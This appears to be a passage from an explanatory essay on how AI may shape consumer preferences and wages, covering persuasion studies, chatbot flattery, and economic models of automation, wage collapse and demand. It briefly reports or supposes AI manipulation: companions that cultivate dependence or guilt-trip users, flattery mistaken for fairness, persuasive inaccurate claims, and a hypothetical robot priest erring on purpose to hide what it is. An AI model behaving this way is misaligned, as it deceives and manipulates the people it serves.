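A person might be willing to pay up to $10 a month for a walking club but only $4 for an AI companion that costs $8, so they don't buy the companion. The seller then offers a free month, during which the companion is charming and always available. By the end, the person would pay $12 for it and has lost interest in walking, so they subscribe. This leaves them $4 better off by their new preferences but $4 worse off by their old ones, and the market treats the sale as voluntary in both cases.

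Consumers are not sovereign if the seller decides what they choose, and their satisfaction is no longer independent evidence that the product is good.

Wants that come from other people can still be genuine. Someone who learns to love opera from an enthusiastic teacher has gained something, even if the teacher sells opera tickets. A reasonable test is whether the person would still approve of the change if they understood how it came about. The opera lover probably would, but a subscriber to an AI companion might not, and the seller has little reason to find out.

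It is unclear how close current AI comes to having this power. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. A single session had no detectable effect on people's desire for AI companionship a month later. People who had repeated sessions over a month ended up wanting it more than people who had only one, but the two groups came from separate studies, so the comparison doesn't prove that repeated use caused the difference.

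The evidence on persuasion is better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people discussed a topic by text with either an AI or a human persuader. On British policy questions, elite competitive debaters shifted people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. The AI shifted it by a further 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

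On the policy questions, the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

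When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, they found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid volunteers who gave a conversation their attention for 10 minutes or more, which is more than most advertisers get. These adults' opinions largely drifted back, so they were not much like Kulveit's five-year-old. That is somewhat reassuring about lasting changes to what people want, but less so about single purchases, where the persuasion has to last only until the customer pays, or about a companion that talks to its user every day and can renew the effect each time.

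### What can reputation, competition and the law correct?

Reputation gives sellers a reason to fix faults that people notice. It helped to end the GPT-4o episode because the flattery was so crude that users complained and the press reported it, and it would catch the seller of the watch case too. It does much less to curb subtle flattery, which study participants mistook for fairness. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may like a model less once they can see that it is flattering them. Telling people that advice comes from an AI won't achieve this, since in one of the team's later experiments the advice had the same influence whether people believed it came from an AI or a person.

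Competition lets unhappy customers switch and gives companies a reason to expose their rivals' lies. A company that makes real silicone cases would gladly tell shoppers that a rival's are fake. Competition is less likely to correct flattery, because a company that makes its chatbot more candid may lose users to one whose chatbot still flatters them. Candid products can find buyers, as strict coaches do, but those buyers already want candour. Competition can make things worse for outsiders such as Hugging Face, because a company that pays to seal off its tests has higher costs than a rival that doesn't.

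Liability can protect those outsiders. In the example above, sealing off the test costs $2 million and prevents an expected $5 million in damage, so it saves the AI company money if the chance of having to compensate the victim in full exceeds 40%. Lawsuits suit a case like the Hugging Face break-in fairly well, because the culprit is known and the single victim has the money to sue. They don't suit a million slightly worse quarrels, because nobody could prove that a particular friendship ended because of a chatbot, and few people would sue even if they could prove it.

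Consumer law can be enforced without a victim suing. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices, and El and Zou based their check on sales pitches on it. The false claim about silicone would probably violate it. But the law doesn't cover a campaign statement, which isn't a sale, or telling someone they were right to shout at their sister, which isn't a false claim about a product. Companies' own rules fill some of these gaps. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, OpenAI's system rejected the job, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

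Changed preferences are the hardest harm for any of these to address, because the customer sees nothing to complain about. Kulveit thinks the answer may be a kind of paternalism, in which the law protects adults' minds much as it partly protects children's. The law lets adults coax a child into liking vegetables, but not groom the child for sex. He isn't sure this would work, and points out that an economy run this way could no longer rest on the assumption that adults know what they want.

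Many countries restrict how companies sell tobacco and gambling but leave most other choices alone. A law could similarly forbid a companion chatbot to make its user feel guilty for logging off, without an official deciding who should have an AI friend. But such a law would need the support of voters and legislators, who also talk to chatbots. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, the companies that build persuasive AI can decide which positions it will argue for.

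## Could people still earn money if AI did most paid work?

Reviews, competition and consumer law protect people who have money to spend. Most people get that money by working. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could cut off this income through a long series of ordinary business decisions, without anyone intending it.

### From lost jobs to lost influence

The argument begins with a firm comparing the cost of a worker with the cost of an AI system that can do the same job. Kulveit and colleagues expect four pressures to favour the AI:

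- Competition. A firm whose managers check every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI choose suppliers and plan investments.
- Copying. An accountant needs years of training, but a firm can copy a good AI accountant for the price of the computing power and run it day and night.
- Regulation. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and keep workplaces safe. Few comparable rules apply to AI.
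- Expectations. If students think AI will soon translate well, fewer of them will study translation, and firms will train fewer translators. Good human translators then become scarcer, which makes AI more attractive.

Workers replaced by earlier machines mostly found other jobs. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could do both. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, says in a talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. He argues that it has done so since the Industrial Revolution because human labour was the scarcest input to production. For most of history before then, land was scarcer and people were easy to replace.

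If AI does the work, money that used to go to workers goes to whoever owns the AI. Households can then buy less, unless governments redistribute income on a scale that Kulveit and colleagues call unprecedented. Firms also lose customers, but firms that seek profit will respond by making fewer things for households and more for whoever can still buy them.

A lower labour share does not necessarily mean lower spending, because a small share of a large economy can be a lot of money. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. If output grows to 1,000 and the labour share falls to 10%, wages rise to 100 and workers are better off. If the share instead falls to 3%, wages halve to 30.

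The case where wages reach 100 resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. People stay prosperous but direct a shrinking part of the economy, and rapid growth hides the change. Eventually, most economic activity might be building computing facilities for purposes unrelated to people. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain even basic goods. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop maintaining the supply chains people need because other customers pay better. People could be unable to afford a flat even while entertainment is almost free, since entertainment needs little besides computing power.

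### Does comparative advantage guarantee a wage?

Economists have a standard reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do. Even someone who is worse at everything has a comparative advantage in something, meaning they give up less of other things to make it than others would. Suppose that in an hour a chip can produce 100 designs or 10 meals, and a person can produce one design or one meal.

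| | Designs per hour | Meals per hour | Designs given up for each meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The chip is better at both jobs, but people have the comparative advantage in meals. With one chip-hour and ten human hours, people could make 10 designs while the chip makes 10 meals. If they swap jobs, they still make 10 meals, but 100 designs instead of 10.

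A human cook can earn good money when chips are scarce. If designs sell for $1 each, a chip that produces 100 designs an hour brings in $100. The same chip could cook 10 meals an hour, so its owner would not switch it to cooking for less than $10 a meal. A human who cooks one meal an hour can therefore charge up to $10 for it and earn up to $10 an hour.

Now suppose chips become so plentiful that a chip-hour costs $1. A machine-made meal then costs 10 cents, and a cook who charges more will lose the customer. People still have the same comparative advantage in meals and can still trade, but an hour of their work earns at most 10 cents.

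This cook isn't necessarily poor, because meals have become cheaper too. An hour of cooking still buys one meal, or ten designs that would take ten hours to make by hand. If people needed only meals and designs, cheap chips would have made them better off.

But meals also need ingredients. Suppose these cost 90 cents a meal, perhaps because farms compete for land with the solar panels that power data centres. A machine-made meal now costs $1. The cook can also sell a meal for $1, but keeps only 10 cents after paying for the ingredients. The cook must therefore work ten hours to buy one meal, and thirty hours to buy three meals for a single day. Horses were in a similar position after lorries arrived, when they could still pull carts but their work was no longer worth the price of their feed. Comparative advantage ensures that the cook can still do useful work, but not that the work pays a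 living wage.

In this example, AI both designs and cooks, although people sometimes take comparative advantage to mean that it would leave all the cooking to humans. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter written for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), points out that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods and sets their relative price. AI does the same here because chips are plentiful, so a meal can't cost more than 10 cents plus ingredients.

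### What limits wages in Restrepo's model?

Restrepo builds a general model on this logic. He assumes the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with some finite amount of computing power. He also assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit. People and machines can then both contribute to any kind of work:

work done = hours of human labour + (computing power used ÷ computing power needed to replace one human hour)

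In the example above, a tenth of a chip-hour replaces an hour of human cooking, so five hours of human cooking and one chip-hour make 5 + 1 ÷ 0.1 = 15 meals.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, unless the price of that work rises without limit. Producing food and energy are likely examples. Supplementary work, such as crafts or live performance, is work that people value but growth does not depend on.

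In the model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people grew food while machines did everything else. Computing power would keep growing but the number of farmers would not, so food would become scarcer compared with other goods. Its price would rise until using machines to farm became profitable. Some people might go on farming, but they would no longer hold back growth.

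From then on, the cost of replacing people with computers limits their wages:

highest possible wage = price of computing power × computing power needed to replace an hour of work

An hour of cooking saves a tenth of a chip-hour, so at $1 per chip-hour, the limit on the cook's wage is 10 cents an hour. Workers earn most in the job that saves the most computing power, so a person would choose cooking over designing, where an hour saves only a hundredth of a chip-hour. Supplementary work that isn't automated pays less than the limit, because someone would automate it if it paid more.

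Since wages stop growing and output does not, the labour share falls towards zero. Restrepo illustrates this by comparing brains with computers. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations a second, that all the world's computers together can perform 10^21, and that they might one day reach 10^54. Eight billion brains would then be a negligible part of the total, but today, even on the low estimate, those brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. The comparison is rough, because the figure for computers dates from 2023 and companies have built many data centres since. Software may also need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job, which would lower the limit on wages and make the labour share fall sooner.

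A falling labour share doesn't have to mean lower wages. Restrepo argues that total wages would end up at least as high as before AGI. If 1% of workers, with a typical mix of skills, moved to an island without AI, they could produce as much per person as they did in the old economy. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, the move would raise total output, because workers in a competitive market earn what their work adds. But a competitive market already produces as much as it can, so the move can't raise output. The workers must therefore earn at least their old wages.

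The islanders need land, however. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production depends on other scarce resources, because the island has to compete with the AI economy for them, as happened to the cook who had to buy ingredients. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that people's total income from wages and land would still rise, since they own the land too. But a higher total doesn't guarantee that people who own no land, such as a cook who rents a room, would be better off.

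The result also covers only the total, so some workers can lose while others gain. The comparison is with an economy in which computers do no work. Computers already do a good deal of work, which may have raised today's wages, so the result doesn't rule out a fall from today's level.

How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a job only once it is worth the cost, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for software that can do the job, wages can drop suddenly. For example, a translator might move from manuals to contracts to live negotiations as AI learns each in turn, perhaps earning more at each stage because the remaining skill is scarce. Once AI can also handle negotiations, the translator has no other translation work to move to, and the wage falls to the cost of the computing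 power needed to do the job.

### How could wages rise and then collapse?

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) concentrates on the transition rather than its outcome. It divides work into tiny tasks and ranks them by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and people have to do the rest. Producing finished goods takes all kinds of tasks, so a shortage of one kind reduces the value of the others.

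When machines take over a task, the economy produces more and the tasks that still need people become more valuable, which pushes wages up. But the people who used to do the automated task now compete for the remaining ones, which pushes wages down. Early on, the gain in output matters more and wages rise. Later, so many workers compete for the few remaining tasks that wages fall.

Wages can rise with automation and then fall abruptly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there is ten times as much capital as labour, and the tasks depend strongly on one another. Wages rise to nearly seven times their original level by the time machines can do about 83% of tasks, but are back at that original level by the time machines can do 91%. At that point workers are interchangeable with machines and no longer earn more for being scarce.

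This is consistent with Restrepo's argument. Wages in the example never fall below their level in an economy without automation, but someone who began work near the peak would still lose most of their pay.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They rise along with output, by about 2% a year |
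| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year. Yet with Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a loss of nearly two thirds. The scenarios' 5- and 20-year timelines come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, not from the model.

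Wages recover after the bout of automation because people save and invest. As machines and buildings accumulate, the labour needed to work with them becomes scarce again. If some tasks always remain for people, long-run wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year makes wages grow by 2% a year, and automating 9% makes them grow by 18%. Beyond that, faster automation hurts workers. Wage growth falls to 8% when 14% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, and above 18% wages drop to their floor and stay there.

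Much therefore depends on whether human work includes tasks of unlimited complexity. Korinek and Suh mention the brain's finite computing capacity as a reason to doubt this. But they point out that a society can reserve some tasks for people even when machines could do them.

Other assumptions matter almost as much. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. If AI speeds up research instead, wages can recover from a collapse and grow very fast. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to occur but do not combine them in one model. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of the most skilled workers may earn more and more while everyone else's wages fall to the minimum.

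### Work that people want a person to do

Some customers might pay for human work even if a machine could do it equally well. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to reserve for people, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when full automation is possible.

In one simulation, a government that wants the fastest wage growth lets automation run freely for 14 years and then slows it. Workers gain enormously, but the economy eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. This is an argument against reserving factory work for people, since buyers of screws don't care who made them. The argument is weaker for work such as giving sermons, because the simulation treats human and machine work as the same product, and a congregation that wants a human priest loses nothing by having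 one.

Restrepo argues that enough computing power could in principle make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI knew them perfectly, was always available and matched the best therapists in the world, and whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor. It is hard to answer yes to the second question. But replacing people can be possible without being worthwhile. Restrepo thinks that hospitality, live performance and entertainment may take so much computing power to replicate that people keep this work, though at wages below his limit.

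His argument about the human touch fits medicine well, because patients mainly want to get better. In some other work, the person is part of what customers pay for. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, and fans still watch people play. But only a few players make a good living from it.

Restrepo's limit on wages would not apply to work of this kind, because no amount of computing power could replace it. A diner might pay $20 for a meal because a person cooked it, even though a machine would make the same meal for $1. Total wages would then depend on what share of their income buyers spend on human work. In the economy that grew from 100 to 1,000, a share of 6% would keep total wages at their old level of 60.

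That seems achievable, but millions of people who have lost other jobs would also want to cook for the diner, which would push down the price of a human-made meal. If most income goes to the owners of computing power, workers will also depend on what those owners like, and they may want a few hundred famous chefs rather than several million ordinary ones. Persuasive machines could also weaken the preference for human work. Korinek and Suh suggest that a robot priest might make deliberate mistakes so that nobody notices it is a robot.

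### What do the job figures show so far?

The best-known American evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's paper "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", which uses payroll records from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider, to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. They summarise its August 2026 revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

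Researchers find no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, hence the 19% gap. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of the exposed jobs have disappeared. Some young people who would have become programmers may have taken other work, as a designer in the earlier example might move to the kitchen. They would widen the gap by both lowering employment in the exposed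 occupations and raising it in the others.

Several details fit the idea that AI is replacing workers. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help them work. Young workers have lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while employment has grown among experienced workers whose jobs rely on knowledge gained through practice. Firms seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. This could cause problems later, because people who never get a first job can't gain that practical knowledge. The drop in hiring also resembles the pressure from expectations that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

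When the first version of the study appeared in 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates for the gap instead, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they control for exposure to rate rises and remote work or leave out technology firms. Interest rates are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

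Other objections are harder to dismiss, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise most of them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it opened before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how the researchers set them up. The researchers say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI has caused.

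SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. This makes it less likely that the pattern is limited to ADP's customers. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a decline that began much earlier must have had another cause as well.

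AI has hardly affected pay so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find changes mainly in employment rather than base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* projects that pay will change too. In each of its scenarios, workers move from cognitive occupations, where wages grow more slowly than they would without AI, to other work, where wages grow faster. Even in the most extreme scenario, in which AI raises GDP by 32% by 2030, workers change the kind of work they do, but paid work does not end. These projections come from a company that sells AI, and they fall well short of the full automation that Restrepo models.

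Steady pay and employment among experienced workers are good for them, and are evidence against the claim that AI has already made human labour unnecessary. They are much weaker evidence about what happens later. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise for a time whether they later keep rising or collapse, so we can't infer from rising wages which will happen.

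## Must companies protect their customers' incomes?

Some argue that companies couldn't let wages collapse. People without wages buy very little, so companies would have to protect their customers' incomes to stay in business. The writer Martin Ford starts from the same fact but argues that an economy built on mass markets must decline once machines do most jobs. The economist Alex Imas quotes Ford's argument in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*

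Companies as a group might well want to keep their customers' incomes from falling. But each employer decides on its own whether to lay off a bookkeeper, and she spends almost all her wages at other companies.

### Ten firms and one worker

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) turns this observation into a model. Identical firms in one industry each have the same number of tasks and decide how many to hand to AI. They all decide once, at the same time, so none can respond to its rivals' choices. Workers who lose their jobs lose whatever wages they don't recover through new work or benefits. Workers then spend part of their income on the industry's products, and the firms divide the sales.

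Suppose there are ten firms. A worker earns $50,000 and spends $40,000 of it on the industry's products, and AI can do the same job for $30,000. A firm that replaces the worker saves $20,000. If the worker finds no other income, the industry loses $40,000 in sales, but this firm loses only a tenth of that:

one firm's gain = $20,000 − ($40,000 ÷ 10) = $16,000

ten firms' combined gain = $20,000 − $40,000 = −$20,000

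The other nine firms lose $4,000 each, or $36,000 in total, so the industry ends up worse off even though the firm that made the decision profits.

If all ten firms replace one worker, each saves $20,000 and loses $40,000 in sales, so they would all have been better off keeping their workers. But a firm that keeps its worker while the other nine go ahead loses $36,000 in sales and saves nothing. Replacing the worker adds $16,000 to a firm's profit whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated. Even if the managers all understand this and agree to hold back, each would gain $16,000 by breaking the agreement, and rivals can't easily see how much of a firm's work AI is doing.

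Whether a firm gains from replacing a worker depends on how many firms share the lost sales. A monopolist would bear the whole $40,000 loss, so it would keep the worker. With two firms, each would lose $20,000 in sales and break even, and with three or more, replacing the worker is profitable. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the problem to be worst in fragmented industries such as customer support, where thousands of firms are adopting AI at once, and milder among dominant technology companies. This complicates the case for markets, since competition usually makes firms serve their customers well.

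### Why a tax works in the model and a basic income doesn't

Falk and Tsoukalas compare several remedies by asking whether each one changes what a firm gains by replacing one more worker.

A basic income paid to everyone does not remove a firm's incentive to replace a worker. If it adds $100,000 to each firm's sales, the firm receives that money whether or not it keeps the worker, so replacing the worker still adds $16,000 to its profit. A tax on profits does not remove the incentive either. A 25% tax would reduce the gain to $12,000, but the firm would still earn more by replacing the worker.

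Retraining helps more. If the worker finds a new job at half the old pay, the industry loses only $20,000 in sales and the ten firms together break even. But the firm that laid the worker off now gains $18,000, so retraining reduces the damage without discouraging layoffs. Only a new job at full pay would remove the conflict, and Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that people who lost jobs in the past suffered large, lasting cuts in earnings. If new jobs paid better than the old ones, firms would automate too slowly for their own collective good.

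Profit sharing gives some of the savings to people who will spend them. Suppose a law made the ten firms pay half their profits to workers, who spent 80% of that money in the industry. Replacing a worker would still raise a firm's profit, before sharing, by about $14,700. Without such a law, no firm would share its profits to increase sales, because each dollar it gave away would bring back only 8 cents.

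A tax on automation, by contrast, can charge the firm for the losses it imposes on the other nine firms. In the example, the tax is $36,000 per worker replaced. Replacing a worker would then lose the firm $20,000, the same amount the industry loses, so it keeps the worker. The firm would still automate if the savings were large enough. If AI did the job for $5,000 instead of $30,000, the firm would save $45,000, lose $4,000 in sales and pay $36,000 in tax, for a gain of $5,000.

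Such a tax would be hard to run because officials would have to work out how many jobs AI had replaced at each firm, and firms might move the work abroad. Falk and Tsoukalas think that payroll and purchasing records could give a good enough estimate and that countries might need to coordinate.

Falk and Tsoukalas also rank remedies only by their effect on automation, which leaves out whether people will have money. A basic income does not slow automation in the model, but it gives people purchasing power. An automation tax whose revenue goes back to the firms slows automation but gives nothing to the workers whom AI still replaces. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this and suggest spending the revenue on those workers.

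### Where does the worker's $50,000 go?

The example counts every dollar of lost sales as a dollar of lost profit. This is correct in the model, because the firms make as many goods as before and sell them for less, so their costs don't fall. But a real restaurant with fewer diners buys less food. If the ten firms keep 40 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for materials, losing $40,000 in sales reduces their profit by $16,000, less than the $20,000 they save. They gain as a group, and the losses fall on the worker and the firms' suppliers.

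Cheaper AI has the same effect. When it costs $5,000, the ten firms save $45,000 and lose $40,000, so even a single owner of all ten would replace the worker. The trap in its purest form, where firms hurt themselves, therefore occurs only when AI is cheaper than a worker but not very much cheaper. Once AI is cheap enough, even far-sighted and well-coordinated companies can profit from letting their customers' wages disappear.

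The other simplification is to assume that nobody else spends the worker's former $50,000 wage in the industry. After the layoff, $30,000 of it goes to the AI supplier and $20,000 to the firm's owners, so total income is unchanged. Spending on the industry's products falls by $40,000 only if neither of them buys any. Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption for the owners. Even if the owners spend their whole $20,000 on the industry's products, the industry still loses $20,000 in sales, because the payment for AI leaves the industry in the model. That is realistic for one trade or one town, but in a whole economy the AI supplier's engineers, shareholders and builders also buy things.

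Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the problem would be worse in a model with many industries, since layoffs in one would cut spending in all the others. Their argument leaves out that the new income would also spread across industries. They suggest a good test of the theory, which is whether profits fall during mass layoffs. They say that displacement on that scale has not yet happened, and they present the trap as a weakness in the economy rather than a description of its current state.

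### When old software competes with new workers

Automation can shrink an economy when owners spend too little. *Robots Are Us*, a 2015 working paper by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, describes a slower process in which people save too little.

In the model, as Imas explains it, everyone lives for two periods, working in the first and living on savings in the second. Young people's savings pay for the economy's buildings and machines. Some workers write code, which firms combine with machines to make goods. Others provide "prayers", the model's term for services that no machine can provide.

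Code stores programmers' expertise, so a chess program keeps working after they leave, and once it beats every human, nobody needs to pay them to improve it. Suppose programmers write 100 units of code in each period. Firms always have 100 units if none of it lasts into the next period. If 70% of the code survives from each period to the next, firms have 170 units after two periods and 219 after three, and the total approaches 333.

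At first this benefits programmers, because firms will pay more for code that lasts. Wages rise, people save more and the economy grows. But as old code accumulates, new code loses its value. Programmers move into services and push down pay there as well. Young people with lower wages save less, so the next generation has fewer machines to work with and earns even less. A firm could stop this decline only by paying for code it didn't need, which would raise its costs above its rivals'.

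In one simulation of an economy where people save little, the share of code that survives rises from zero to 70%. National income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting point. Wages fall by 25%, and the stock of buildings and machines falls by 65%. Later generations are poorer despite having better technology. People who were already old when the change began do well because they own savings and don't need wages.

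The result depends heavily on how much people save. With a high saving rate, the same improvement in technology leaves everyone permanently better off. Using a related model, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) find in *Robots* that small improvements in robots can make people poorer in the long run even where large ones would make them richer. Imas points out that each period in Benzell and colleagues' model lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments a long time to notice the decline. Benzell and colleagues also find that carefully designed redistribution can prevent it.

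### The memo from June 2028

The argument about vanishing customers reached the stock market in February 2026, when Citrini Research, an investment research firm, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo dated June 2028. They describe it as "a scenario, not a prediction" in its opening, which appears in OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*. In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies under pressure buy more AI to cut costs. By June 2028, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38%, according to IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction*.

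*The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (Hybrid Horizons, 2026) says the memo helped trigger a sell-off on 23 February, when IBM's shares fell by about 13%. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion.

Critics replied quickly, and Fortune (2026) reported that one of them, the trading firm Citadel Securities, mocked the memo's confidence by noting that economists struggle to forecast employment even two months ahead. In *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*, Cingari (2026) reports that other economists said rising productivity has usually fuelled growth. The memo describes a spiral with "no natural brake", but Albrecht argues in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that prices are the brake, because if AI makes more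 goods than people are buying, the goods get cheaper and people buy more of them.

Albrecht is right that cheaper goods weaken the spiral, and his point also applies to the ten firms. They sell as many goods as before at lower prices, so workers who keep their jobs can buy more with the same pay. But lower prices don't help anyone left without an income.

The memo's best-known phrase is "Ghost GDP", meaning output that enriches the owners of computing power without passing through ordinary households. The phrase could describe either of two situations. Every sale has a buyer, whose payment becomes somebody's income, so if GDP and profits are both rising, the economy has plenty of customers, though they may no longer be the people who used to work. If goods pile up unsold, output and profits fall. The memo's high unemployment fits either situation, but its rising profits fit only a change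 of customers, while its 38% fall in share prices looks more like a slump.

### How likely is a slump?

Imas, who directs research on the economics of AI at Google DeepMind, worked out what it would take for advanced AI to shrink an economy by destroying demand. In his example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn and owners spend 20 cents. People also do some spending that doesn't depend on their current income. Output then equals what people buy:

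output = spending that doesn't depend on income ÷ (1 − average share of each extra dollar spent)

At the start, workers receive 60% of income, so the average share of income spent is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. With 38 of spending that doesn't depend on income, output is 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100. AI then cuts the workers' portion of income to 5%, and the average share spent drops to 0.235. Lower prices raise the other spending only slightly, to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52, although the economy could produce far more than 100.

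This version leaves out investment. Imas calculates that to keep output at 100, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than half. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says a collapse is improbable because rich owners would have to reach a hard limit on what they want to buy and also decline to invest the rest. Patel finds it absurd to suppose that owners of machines that can do any job would not want to build more data centres. This is a persuasive argument against a slump, but it also means that more than half the economy might be making new equipment instead of things for households.

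Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, give central banks a larger role. In their model, workers spend everything they earn and owners save much of their income, so spending weakens when automation shifts income from workers to owners. In their main example, the labour share falls from 60% to 57%. From a starting level of 100, output eventually settles at about 93 if the central bank leaves the real interest rate unchanged, or reaches 110 if the bank sets interest rates to keep everyone employed.

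In the slump, total wages fall from 60 to 53 and owners' income is unchanged at 40. In the boom, wages rise from 60 to 63 and owners' income rises from 40 to 47. Owners therefore have a reason to want customers with money, as the reassuring argument supposes, but lower interest rates and more investment can give them that. The labour share falls by the same amount in both cases.

Fornaro and Wolf warn that the central bank might struggle to prevent a slump, though they don't predict one. They give two reasons: interest rates can't go far below zero, and keeping everyone employed may at first require inflation to reduce real wages. They suggest that governments help by subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour.

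### Missing customers and different customers

A fall in total spending and a change in who does the spending can be equally bad for people who live on wages. In this made-up economy, working households lose two thirds of their purchases in both cases:

| Buyer | Before automation | Missing demand | Redirected demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working households | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Owners' households | 20 | 20 | 30 |
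| Firms buying new equipment | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 100 |

When demand falls short, part of the economy stands idle. Firms cut prices to clear their stock, and the central bank cuts interest rates. Shareholders lose money along with workers, so powerful people want the slump to end, and governments know a good deal about ending slumps.

When demand shifts to new buyers, firms can sell everything they make, provided they make what those buyers want. A bakery closes because people in its town have lost their wages, and an electrical contractor takes over the building because a nearby data centre needs wiring. Profits are healthy and no bread is left unsold. An interest rate cut would not bring back the bakery's customers, and could make data centres even cheaper to build. The market has adjusted to its customers, as it is supposed to, so sellers see no problem to correct.

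Current conditions look nothing like a slump caused by a lack of demand. *Liberty Street Economics*, the New York Fed's research blog, reports that six large AI firms committed roughly $300 billion to investment in 2025. This spending has pushed up the prices of some inputs, and the higher costs are now reaching consumer electronics (Liberty Street Economics 2026). People buying laptops are already competing with data centres for parts, on a small scale. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, believes rising share prices have so far supported spending even more than AI investment has, and that both are fragile. A fall in share prices could therefore cause an ordinary recession.

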